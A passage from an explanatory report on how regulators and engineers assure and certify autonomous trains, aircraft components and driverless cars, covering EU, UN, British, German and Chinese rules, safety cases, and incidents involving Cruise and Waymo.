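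EU law gives railway companies three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. They can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk directly. If a technical failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, companies need not reduce the risk further once they have shown that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours. This limit covers only failures, so it does not apply to a controller that correctly follows a bad policy, even if passengers die as a result.

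### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. Aviation engineers normally trace each piece of code back to a written requirement, but they cannot do this for a learning component. EASA therefore proposed "learning assurance", a planned set of actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers must also show that their data represent the conditions in which the component will operate, and that the component performs well enough on data that were not used to train it.

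EASA makes up for the weaker evidence by limiting what learning components may do. The guidance covers only frozen components, and only when a person makes the decisions or can override them. Aviation software has assurance levels that run from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, down to E. EASA will at first accept no learned item at level A or B. If a component learns from unlabelled data, EASA will accept it only at level D. The simulated aircraft that Dennis and Fisher verified chose its own emergency landing site, and it would fall outside these limits if it had learned to do so.

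Formal proof is optional. Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to the main aviation software standard, has allowed engineers to replace some tests with formal analysis. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have also tried formal methods on a neural network that estimates how much longer a bearing will last.

Every applicant has to carry out an ethics-based assessment, using a questionnaire that EASA adapted from a European one with seven headings, including human oversight, fairness and accountability. The applicant's answers do not give the aircraft a ranking of harms. This works as long as a pilot can make the ethical decision.

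EASA (2026) has since consulted on a third issue of the guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and covers operations where the responsible person is far away or absent. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft also introduces a "net safety benefit", under which a component that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure could be catastrophic. Certification has traditionally considered the harm a failure could do and given no credit for lives a system might save.

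These papers are guidance, but binding rules are coming. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation. The industry's own standard on machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing it jointly. In August 2025, they were aiming for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a study of what it lacks for reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

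### Road standards

Car makers use several voluntary standards, each for a different source of danger. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a short circuit in the brake controller. It recommends formal verification of software at its two highest safety levels, but less strongly than some other methods. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers systems that are dangerous even when they work as designed, such as a detector that mistakes a person for a bush. It requires engineers to reduce the risk in known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, gives guidance on safety requirements, training data and safety arguments for AI components.

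UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the maker to write a safety case and have it assessed independently. It does not set an acceptable level of risk or a pass mark. It explicitly excludes the ethical aspects of a product's behaviour, so a car could meet the standard whatever its policy for dividing harm between passengers and pedestrians, as long as the maker argued convincingly that the car was safe.

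### The UN regulations

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, with support from Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it in service. The vehicle must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

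The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Countries that use the global technical regulation, such as the US and China, still have to bring it into their own law, though NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) notes that a country can decline if it explains why in writing. The other version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July 2026 that Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

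Neither version makes formal proof the general test of an automated vehicle. According to a UN working document on GlobalAutoRegs, components in regulated vehicle safety systems do not currently learn on the road. Retraining one creates a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and verify again before releasing it as a controlled software update.

An older UN rule shows what a checkable requirement looks like. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid hitting it whenever:

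time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The other vehicle must also have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the limit is about 2 seconds, or a gap of 40 metres. This is the runtime monitor's stopping rule with a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared. Engineers could prove that a controller meets this rule if the sensors measure the gap correctly.

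No such formula defines a competent and careful driver in general. In May 2026, Britain proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) that each manufacturer should explain how it applies the idea. A manufacturer could compare the car with a model of a reference driver, or describe how a good driver is expected to behave. The model would give engineers something precise to check the car against, but the result would depend on the reaction time and caution they gave the reference driver.

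### European, British and Chinese road law

EU type approval, the official check that a vehicle design may go on sale, has covered fully automated vehicles since 2022. The regulation sets an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the rule of three, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets that target, so manufacturers have to rely on other evidence at first.

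Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall through their use. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. The British test is stricter than a comparison with average drivers. It also requires more than avoiding blame, because a careful driver sometimes slows down when the law does not require it. But courts decide what counts as "careful" case by case, while a driving program has to set a specific speed.

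China's new standard for automated driving, which takes effect for new vehicle types in July 2027, is more specific about emergencies. GlobalAutoRegs reports that if a car with high automation has to stop by itself, it must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. A model checker could verify that a program makes this choice correctly for every combination of failures in a model.

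### How the EU AI Act treats vehicles

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI, but most of them do not apply directly to trains, cars or aircraft. The EU already had approval laws for these products, and legislators did not want two systems for the same vehicle. The Act instead amends those laws. When the European Commission writes new detailed rules under them, it must take into account the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. EASA proposed its specifications in response to this obligation. Until such rules exist for a type of vehicle, the Act changes little for its maker.

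None of those requirements calls for a formal proof. One requires developers of systems that continue to learn to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later training data. For example, a train could learn from its own recorded decisions that passengers can safely wait in tunnels.

For other high-risk products, the Act also has a way to approve continued learning. If the provider defines future changes in advance and documents them at the first assessment, they do not count as a substantial modification and need no new assessment. The proved-safe parameter ranges of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues would suit this well, because a company could declare the ranges and prove that every version inside them meets a requirement. But transport regulators do not have to take this provision into account, so they would have to choose to adopt something like it.

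### Germany's ethical rules

Germany has gone furthest in writing down ethical rules for automated vehicles. In June 2017, a commission appointed by its transport ministry and chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, published 20 rules. These are the ones that bear most directly on how a vehicle behaves:

| Rule | Requirement | Could engineers check it formally? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Automated driving must cause less harm overall than human driving | No, this needs crash data |
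| 5 | Vehicles should drive so that dilemmas do not arise | Partly, for example by proving that a car can always stop within the distance it can see |
| 7 | Harm to animals or property is acceptable if it prevents injury to people | Yes, if the program receives correct labels |
| 8 | Nobody can set a standard answer to a choice between one life and another | No, because there is no right answer to check against |
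| 9 | No distinction between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition | Yes, if the decision program never receives these features |
| 9 | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved | Only after someone defines "involved" |
| 16, 17 | It must always be clear who is driving, and no abrupt handover to a person | Yes, with a time limit for the handover |
| 18 | Learning in service is acceptable only if it improves safety and respects the other rules | Partly, with a fixed monitor or proved-safe ranges |
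| 19 | In an emergency, the vehicle must reach a safe condition by itself | Yes, once someone defines "safe condition" |

Most of the remaining rules concern the state, companies and the public. They deal with licensing, liability, data protection, security and education, so a proof about a vehicle's behaviour could contribute little to meeting them.

Rule 18 is unusual because it addresses continued learning, which most technical rules leave out. The commission also suggested a neutral body to collect scenarios for acceptance tests. This would give engineers the kind of agreed cases that Dennis and Fisher want to check ethical programs against.

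Rule 9 also forbids setting victims off against one another, yet allows that general programming to reduce the number of people injured may be justifiable. The commission's members did not fully agree on how to distinguish the two. In the tunnel fire, a policy of stopping wherever the fewest people die seems to be general programming, because it improves every passenger's chances before anyone knows where the fire will start. But Trentesaux and Karnouskos's digital twin starts from the passengers' actual positions, so it could predict which six people would die at the end of the tunnel. The policy would then let six identifiable people die to save others. A program could make the same choice from the same totals whether or not the victims were identifiable, so a formal check of that choice would not distinguish the two cases.

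### What became law

In 2021, Germany turned some of the rules into law for vehicles that drive without a person in control. The vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The law does not address the number of victims or people who are not involved, so it leaves open whether a car should hit one person to avoid hitting two.

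The EU's 2022 regulation repeats the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. It adds that the car must not treat the lives of people outside it as less important than the lives of those inside. Engineers could turn this into a specification:

The car never imposes a greater risk of death on people outside it in order to spare its passengers a smaller one.

This wording compares the total risk to each group. Another engineer might compare the risk to the most endangered person in each group. Four passengers who each face a 2% risk have a higher total risk than one pedestrian who faces a 5% risk, but the pedestrian is in more danger than any one passenger. The car could therefore put its passengers' safety ahead of the pedestrian's if it compared totals, but not if it compared the highest individual risks. The regulation's wording does not settle which comparison is right.

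The ban on using personal characteristics is hard to verify for a network that works directly from camera images. It is harder still because the ban covers only unavoidable accidents, so a car may still recognise children to slow down near them. Engineers would therefore have to show that information the car uses to drive carefully does not influence its choice in an unavoidable accident.

German law also provides for some conflicts between rules. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, it must put itself in a condition of minimal risk and suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may be elsewhere. Engineers could prove that the car never crosses the line in such a case without approval. This is a good solution when there is time to wait for a decision, but there may not be time if a train is on fire.

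### Process, argument and comparison with people

Regulators accept three main kinds of evidence in place of a proof, often together. The UN rules use all of them.

| What the developer shows | Where it is prominent | A fault that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A sound development process | EASA's learning assurance | The data lack a situation that nobody listed |
| A convincing safety case | UL 4600 | The argument omits a danger, and the assessor does not notice |
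| Performance at least equal to a human's | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | A rare failure, or more risk for a minority |

A sound process makes errors less likely and remains useful when the developer releases a new version. But it is only indirect evidence that a component is good, because careful people can still produce a bad one. An audit also requires someone who knows what good practice looks like. When Britain and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in 2025, GlobalAutoRegs recorded their concern that approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. Regulators have decades of experience judging how programmers write code, but far less judging whether a set of training images is complete.

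A safety case can include a formal proof where one exists, alongside tests and service records. It can therefore combine a proved braking monitor with statistical evidence about the sensors, which makes it the most flexible of the three. Its weakness is that the company seeking approval usually writes it and chooses which claims to argue for. Under UL 4600, these need not include any claims about ethics.

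Comparison with human drivers is the only one of the three that measures what happens to people. It can reveal a false assumption that went undetected despite a good process and a good argument, but only if the resulting accidents happen often enough to be counted. It also works poorly for decisions that people rarely make. Few train drivers have ever chosen where to stop a burning train. None could first simulate how 90 passengers would move, so a controller could outperform a competent driver and still choose badly.

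An overall improvement can also be unfair. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 90 car occupants and 10 cyclists a year, and automated cars would kill 40 occupants and 20 cyclists. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, so the cars would pass a test based on the total, but cyclist deaths would double. The German commission's second rule requires less harm overall, but also puts protecting individuals ahead of adding up benefits. A regulator could enforce both parts by requiring that no group of road users faces more risk than before. It would then have to name the groups and collect enough data on each.

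## How do projects go ahead without a proof?

Projects combine several practical measures, each of which supports at least one of the four claims that a full proof would need.

| Measure | Claim it mainly supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the component before service | All this still holds after learning | The frozen version may be bad, or the world may change |
| Narrowing the operational design domain | The facts are true | Conditions can change during a journey |
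| Proving the conventional parts | The decision follows the policy | A learned part may feed them false facts |
| Leaving ethical judgement to a person | The policy is right | The person may be too late or misinformed |
| Agreeing a written policy with those affected | The policy is right | People may miss what the policy implies |
| Rehearsing decisions in simulation | The decision follows the policy | The simulator may leave something out |
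| Logging decisions for review | All four, but only afterwards | The harm has already happened |
| Releasing in stages | The facts are true | Rare events may not occur in the early stages |

Freezing a component keeps the evidence about it valid, but its surroundings can still change. Engineers call a change in what the sensors pick up "data drift" and a change in what the component should detect "concept drift". Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, set concept drift aside for a driverless regional train because people will not evolve during the train's lifetime. Data drift is harder to dismiss, because a detector frozen before electric scooters became common may have been trained without any examples of people riding them across a track.

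An operational design domain can exclude conditions that a component handles badly, such as fog or high speed. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes a German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, that gives rail engineers a common way to write these conditions down. The train also has to detect when it has left the domain, because fog can form during a journey. Excluding tunnels would remove the tunnel fire from the problem but restrict the train to lines without tunnels.

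Engineers can prove properties of the conventional parts without understanding the learned part, as long as they allow for its mistakes. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) applies this idea to a train that must recognise signals while shunting. Its formal model replaces the signal detector with the detector's possible results: a correct detection, a missed signal, or the detection of a signal that is not there. The researchers then connected a real detector to the model in simulation and gave it photographs that matched the train's position. A proof about such a model can establish how the train responds to a missed stop signal, but not how often the detector will miss one.

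Leaving the ethical judgement to a person takes time. Suppose control centre staff need 30 seconds to understand a fire alarm and respond. A train at 30 metres per second covers 900 metres in that time, and may enter a tunnel it could have stopped short of. The train therefore needs a default action for those 30 seconds, which somebody has to choose in advance.

Projects can settle such defaults in a written policy. Farrell and colleagues describe a hospital system, DAISY, that suggests diagnoses and tests for emergency patients. Its developers worked with clinicians and patients. Clinicians specified the rules, and a clinician makes the final judgement. A policy for a burning train would affect firefighters and passengers on other trains, who are easy to forget because they are not on board. Even a policy that everyone affected has approved may have unexpected results, as with the smart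 home that would not evacuate.

Simulation can expose such surprises before anyone is hurt. Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2020), in *Digital Twin*, suggested using a digital twin to study the ethical impact of a machine's decisions. Designers could simulate the tunnel fire with a wheelchair user in the last coach or a second train behind. They could then show the results to the people who had agreed to the policy, because most people find it easier to object to a particular outcome than to a general rule.

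A decision log helps investigators find out which claim failed. It should record the software version, the facts the controller used, the options it compared, its prediction for each, and its choice. Suppose a train whose policy is to minimise deaths stops inside a tunnel and 27 people die:

- If the controller had predicted 27 deaths there and 6 at the exit, it did not follow its policy.
- If it had predicted fewer deaths inside the tunnel than at the exit, its facts or forecasts were probably wrong.
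- If its forecasts were good but left out firefighters because the policy did not count them, the policy may be wrong.
- If the previous software version would have driven out on the same inputs, an update introduced the fault.

Releasing a system in stages limits the harm while evidence builds up. A railway might first run empty trains between a depot and a station. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails. These runs would provide almost no evidence about fires on trains full of passengers.

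### A small safety case for the tunnel fire

A safety case brings these measures together in one argument. Engineers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. For a train with the ethical controller, the top claim could be:

If a fire breaks out on board in or near a tunnel on this line, the train chooses an acceptable place to stop.

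The rest of the case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The controller always picks the lawful stop with the fewest predicted deaths | A model checker's proof | An error in the tool or the specification |
| Picking the fewest deaths is acceptable | An agreement with passenger groups, staff and fire services, after they have reviewed simulated cases | Somebody affected was not asked |
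| The train detects the fire and knows where it is | Alarm tests, and checks of the map and position sensors | Real fires differ from test fires |
| The forecasts rank the stopping places correctly | Fire experiments, evacuation drills and simulations | Few experiments resemble a full train on fire |
| The train runs the version that the assessors approved | A frozen program, with a new assessment for each update | The line or its passengers change |

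The forecasts are the most likely source of error. Suppose that, in a real fire, the controller has a one-in-a-million chance of not following its policy, the train has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing to detect the fire, and the forecasts have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the stops wrongly. The chance of a bad choice is then up to about 10.1%. A perfect fire detector would reduce this only to 10.0%, whereas forecasts that were wrong one time in 100 would reduce it to 1.1%. The project should therefore pay for fire experiments before it improves the proof or the alarm.

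A safety case also has to state its assumptions. This one assumes that no second train is following through the tunnel. When assessors look for ways the top claim could be false even though all the evidence is sound, they often find a missing assumption of this kind.

### A driverless train designed for approval

Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte (2022), in *Standardisation Consideration for Autonomous Train Control*, worked out what a driverless train on ordinary open track would have to look like for assessors to approve it. They found three gaps in the existing train standards:

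- The safety of a learned part depends on complete and unbiased training data, not only on a correct specification and program.
- A train that makes its own plans can change its behaviour after approval, as it learns or updates its beliefs.
- The controller takes over laws and ethical rules that used to be the driver's responsibility, so somebody has to check that it applies them correctly.

Their design avoids the second gap by fixing all the train's safety decisions in advance in a conventional program, the kernel. If there is an obstacle far ahead, the kernel slows the train on the assumption that the obstacle will move. If it does not move, the kernel stops the train. If the obstacle is too close for the service brakes, the kernel uses the emergency brakes. Engineers can specify and approve all of this under the existing standards. Trentesaux and others had proposed trains that continually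 adapt their own plans, but Peleska and colleagues consider these the least likely to become certifiable.

In the safety-critical part of the design, AI only interprets what the sensors pick up. It may support five functions, each with its own dangerous error:

| Function | Dangerous error |
|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | Reports a clear track when something is on it |
| Precise positioning | Reports no error when the estimated position is wrong |
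| Supervision of boarding | Reports nobody at the doors when passengers are still there |
| Signal recognition | Misses a stop signal or a speed restriction |
| Monitoring of the train's condition | Reports no fault when there is one |

For the first four functions, Peleska and colleagues use two separate channels, such as a neural network and conventional image processing, and a voter selects the safer result. If one channel reports a stop signal and the other does not, the train stops. If their results keep conflicting about an obstacle, the voter reports a failure, and the train slows down or a person takes over.

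The benefit depends on the channels making different mistakes, as it does with separately written programs that vote. If each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. That rises to about once in 10,000 if a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as dark clothing at night. Peleska and colleagues propose checking that the channels reach their answers for different reasons. For example, one might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille.

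They did not assess the fifth function. Train staff judge the condition of a train largely by experience, and it was unclear how to specify how well a machine would have to do this. Noticing a smoking brake would probably come under this function, so their assessment does not cover how the train in the running example would discover the fire.

To assess the design against the UL 4600 standard, Peleska and colleagues listed the hazards and a countermeasure for each, defined the operational design domain, and then examined every stage from the sensors to the brakes. They concluded that freight and metro trains of this design could be certified, but not high-speed passenger trains, because experiments had tested obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h. On modern lines that transmit signals to the train electronically, a freight train would need AI only for obstacle detection.

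This was a thought experiment without risk figures. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a follow-up on driverless freight trains, uses the same redundant design and proposes a way to verify the networks that classify obstacles. According to the paper, there were still no approved standards for certifying autonomous trains.

The design does little about the third gap, because its list of hazards does not include having to choose between harms. It could also make the outcome of a tunnel fire worse. If both channels lose their sensors, the train makes an emergency stop and waits for a person to take over. Smoke could block the view of two cameras at once, and the train would then stop inside the tunnel, which was the worst option in the simulation by Trentesaux and Karnouskos.

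### safe.trAIn

In the German project safe.trAIn, a group led by Siemens tried a similar argument on a learned detector. From January 2022 to March 2025, the group developed a prototype that detects people and large objects in front of a driverless regional train. They tested it mainly in a virtual test field, using real and synthetic data, because test runs on a working railway are difficult to arrange. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* that the project aimed to show how a safety case would work, rather than to produce a complete one.

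Their argument rests on five kinds of evidence: a suitable development process, backups that use different sensors and methods, signs that the system produces correct results for the right reasons, testing, and monitoring in service. For the learned parts, the partners used a method that *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes. Engineers start from a list of known AI weaknesses, such as a lack of robustness, and turn each one into goals for the particular use, then into requirements they can check. For robustness, an obstacle detector might have to find at least 99% of people 300 metres away in heavy rain. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that experts have to judge where to set such thresholds, because it is not always clear how one weakness affects the safety of the whole train.

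The list for the driverless train had 22 concerns. The partners found suitable methods for most of them, but could not demonstrate that they had dealt with four:

- Synthetic images may differ from real ones in ways that matter.
- The detector may be unreliable in unusual situations.
- Nobody had shown that the system handles uncertainty well enough.
- The data may drift after the train enters service.

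The project either had not addressed the last two or had not applied the available methods to them, so these results do not show that the methods fail. Unusual situations are a more basic problem, because engineers would first have to find the situations that matter.

Two testing companies, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD, were partners in the project and assessed the draft safety case. According to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the detector did not achieve the required range of 600 metres. A train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared can stop within 600 metres from about 125 km/h, ignoring reaction time. If its detector were reliable only up to 300 metres, the train could travel at no more than 88 km/h. Restricting the operational design domain to lower speeds could therefore make up for a shorter range.

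In *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, Röhrig (2025) reports TÜV Rheinland's verdict that the detector was not yet good enough for its intended use and that the safety case was unconvincing in many respects. The partners had not fully justified their thresholds or shown that their tests were representative. To show that the detector reached its correct answers for the right reasons, they used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced its answer. Röhrig found that the value of the heatmaps depends heavily on who interprets them. He still considers the general method promising if engineers apply it more thoroughly.

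The accounts differ on the backups. Meller and colleagues describe combining different sensors and methods as a main design principle, and they built a prototype that merges the results. Röhrig writes that the project considered such separate paths but did not implement them. Both could be correct if the partners combined several sensors without showing that the sensors' errors were independent. Röhrig also says it was unclear whether the combined system performed better than its individual parts.

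The partners also added a "section 2½" to the usual railway safety report. It covers dangerous faults that tests have revealed but engineers cannot remove, often because retraining would have unwanted side effects. Reporting these faults is more honest than leaving them out, but somebody still has to decide whether a train with a known fault is acceptable. Röhrig observes that assessors of AI have to rely much more on their own expertise than assessors of conventional systems, who mainly check compliance with rules.

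Measuring the people whom the detector would replace can make that judgement less subjective. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) provides 711 measurements from controlled experiments that recorded train drivers' reaction times and distances to the obstacle for different speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts. An assessor could use these figures to set a threshold for detection, but not to set one for deciding where to stop a burning train.

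Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* describes a later demonstration by a related project, AutomatedTrain, in which Siemens Mobility worked with Deutsche Bahn and others. After receiving a command to start, a train tested itself and travelled without a driver from its depot to its starting station, reacting to obstacles on the way. The project chose a narrow task for its first use case, as a staged release should. The run showed that such operation is technically feasible, and the partners describe their results as groundwork for future approval.

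### An underwater vehicle

A project under DARPA, the US military's research agency, combined proofs with a structured argument. Farrell and colleagues describe its vehicle, a low-cost underwater robot that follows a pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles. The robot has no GPS and limited communication, and it senses its surroundings only through sonar. Ocean currents also push it off course.

The engineers used bowtie diagrams to organise the dangers. Each diagram has one unwanted event in the middle, such as losing track of the pipe, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The barriers that should stop each cause or consequence are drawn between it and the event. A Goal Structuring Notation tree then connects the barriers to claims and evidence.

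Different methods supported different parts of the argument. The engineers verified properties of the neural networks that label the sonar images, and some aspects of the closed loop formed by the controller and the vehicle. They tested their models by simulation. During a mission, the vehicle's software could recalculate where the vehicle might end up, allowing for uncertainty about its surroundings, while runtime monitors checked for faults.

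This arrangement makes partial proofs useful. A proof that small changes to a sonar image do not change its labels establishes little about a whole mission, but it can support one branch of the argument while tests and monitors support others. This case is easier than that of a passenger train because nobody is on board. The mission also has an agreed aim, so the engineers could focus on whether the vehicle achieved it safely.

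### Cruise: a fallback that did harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath.

The taxi's fallback after some kinds of collision was to pull over, which is often a good choice because it clears the road for other traffic. The software had wrongly classified this crash as a side impact and did not recognise that a person was under the car. The failure was therefore mainly in the claim that the facts are true.

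The policy was also at fault, because it let the taxi move after hitting somebody without first establishing where that person was. Unlike the burning train, the taxi should have stayed where it was. Both cases show why a safety case has to state the conditions in which a fallback is safe and provide evidence that the vehicle can recognise them.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles and changed it so that a taxi would stay still after a similar collision. However, a car that has stopped on a level crossing may need to move.

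Review after the accident also failed. Cruise had a recording of the accident, but its first reports to regulators left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report with the federal government and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the next month. A decision log is useful only if its holders share it, so a regulator needs a right to see the original data.

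### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo taxi driving round one. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October, and that schools in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passings.

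Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) says the company updated the software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. The Austin schools reported five more incidents in November after the update. In December, Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

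This rule would be easy to write in temporal logic, where U stands for "until":

stopped for a school bus → (stopped U signals off)

Once a car has stopped for a school bus, it must stay stopped until the bus turns off its signals, but detecting whether the signals are on is harder.

An incident on 12 January 2026 illustrates the difficulty. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car drove past while children were boarding, but nobody was hurt.

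Leaving the judgement to a person was the measure that failed here. The car would have obeyed the law if it had waited. Its planning program could even have satisfied the formula, because the assistant had told it that the signals were off. A rule like Peleska and colleagues' voter would be safer, because the car would drive on only if the assistant reported that the signals were off and its own sensors confirmed it. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind a parked bus, but protecting children justifies that delay.

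Comparing the car with human drivers would not have been much of a safeguard either. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. A car could break this law less often than the people around it and still regularly endanger children. These incidents also would not appear in Waymo's crash statistics unless the car hit somebody. The evidence came mainly from schools, whose buses carry cameras.

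Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a second inquiry after the recall, on 9 November 2026, to find out whether the update had corrected the fault. Most of the incidents had happened after November 2025, when Waymo said that all the affected vehicles had the new software, so the evidence that the update worked was too weak to settle the matter.

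Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Later changes may have worked, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the authorities to act on it. A count of how many stopped school buses the cars met in that time, and how many they passed, would be much better evidence.
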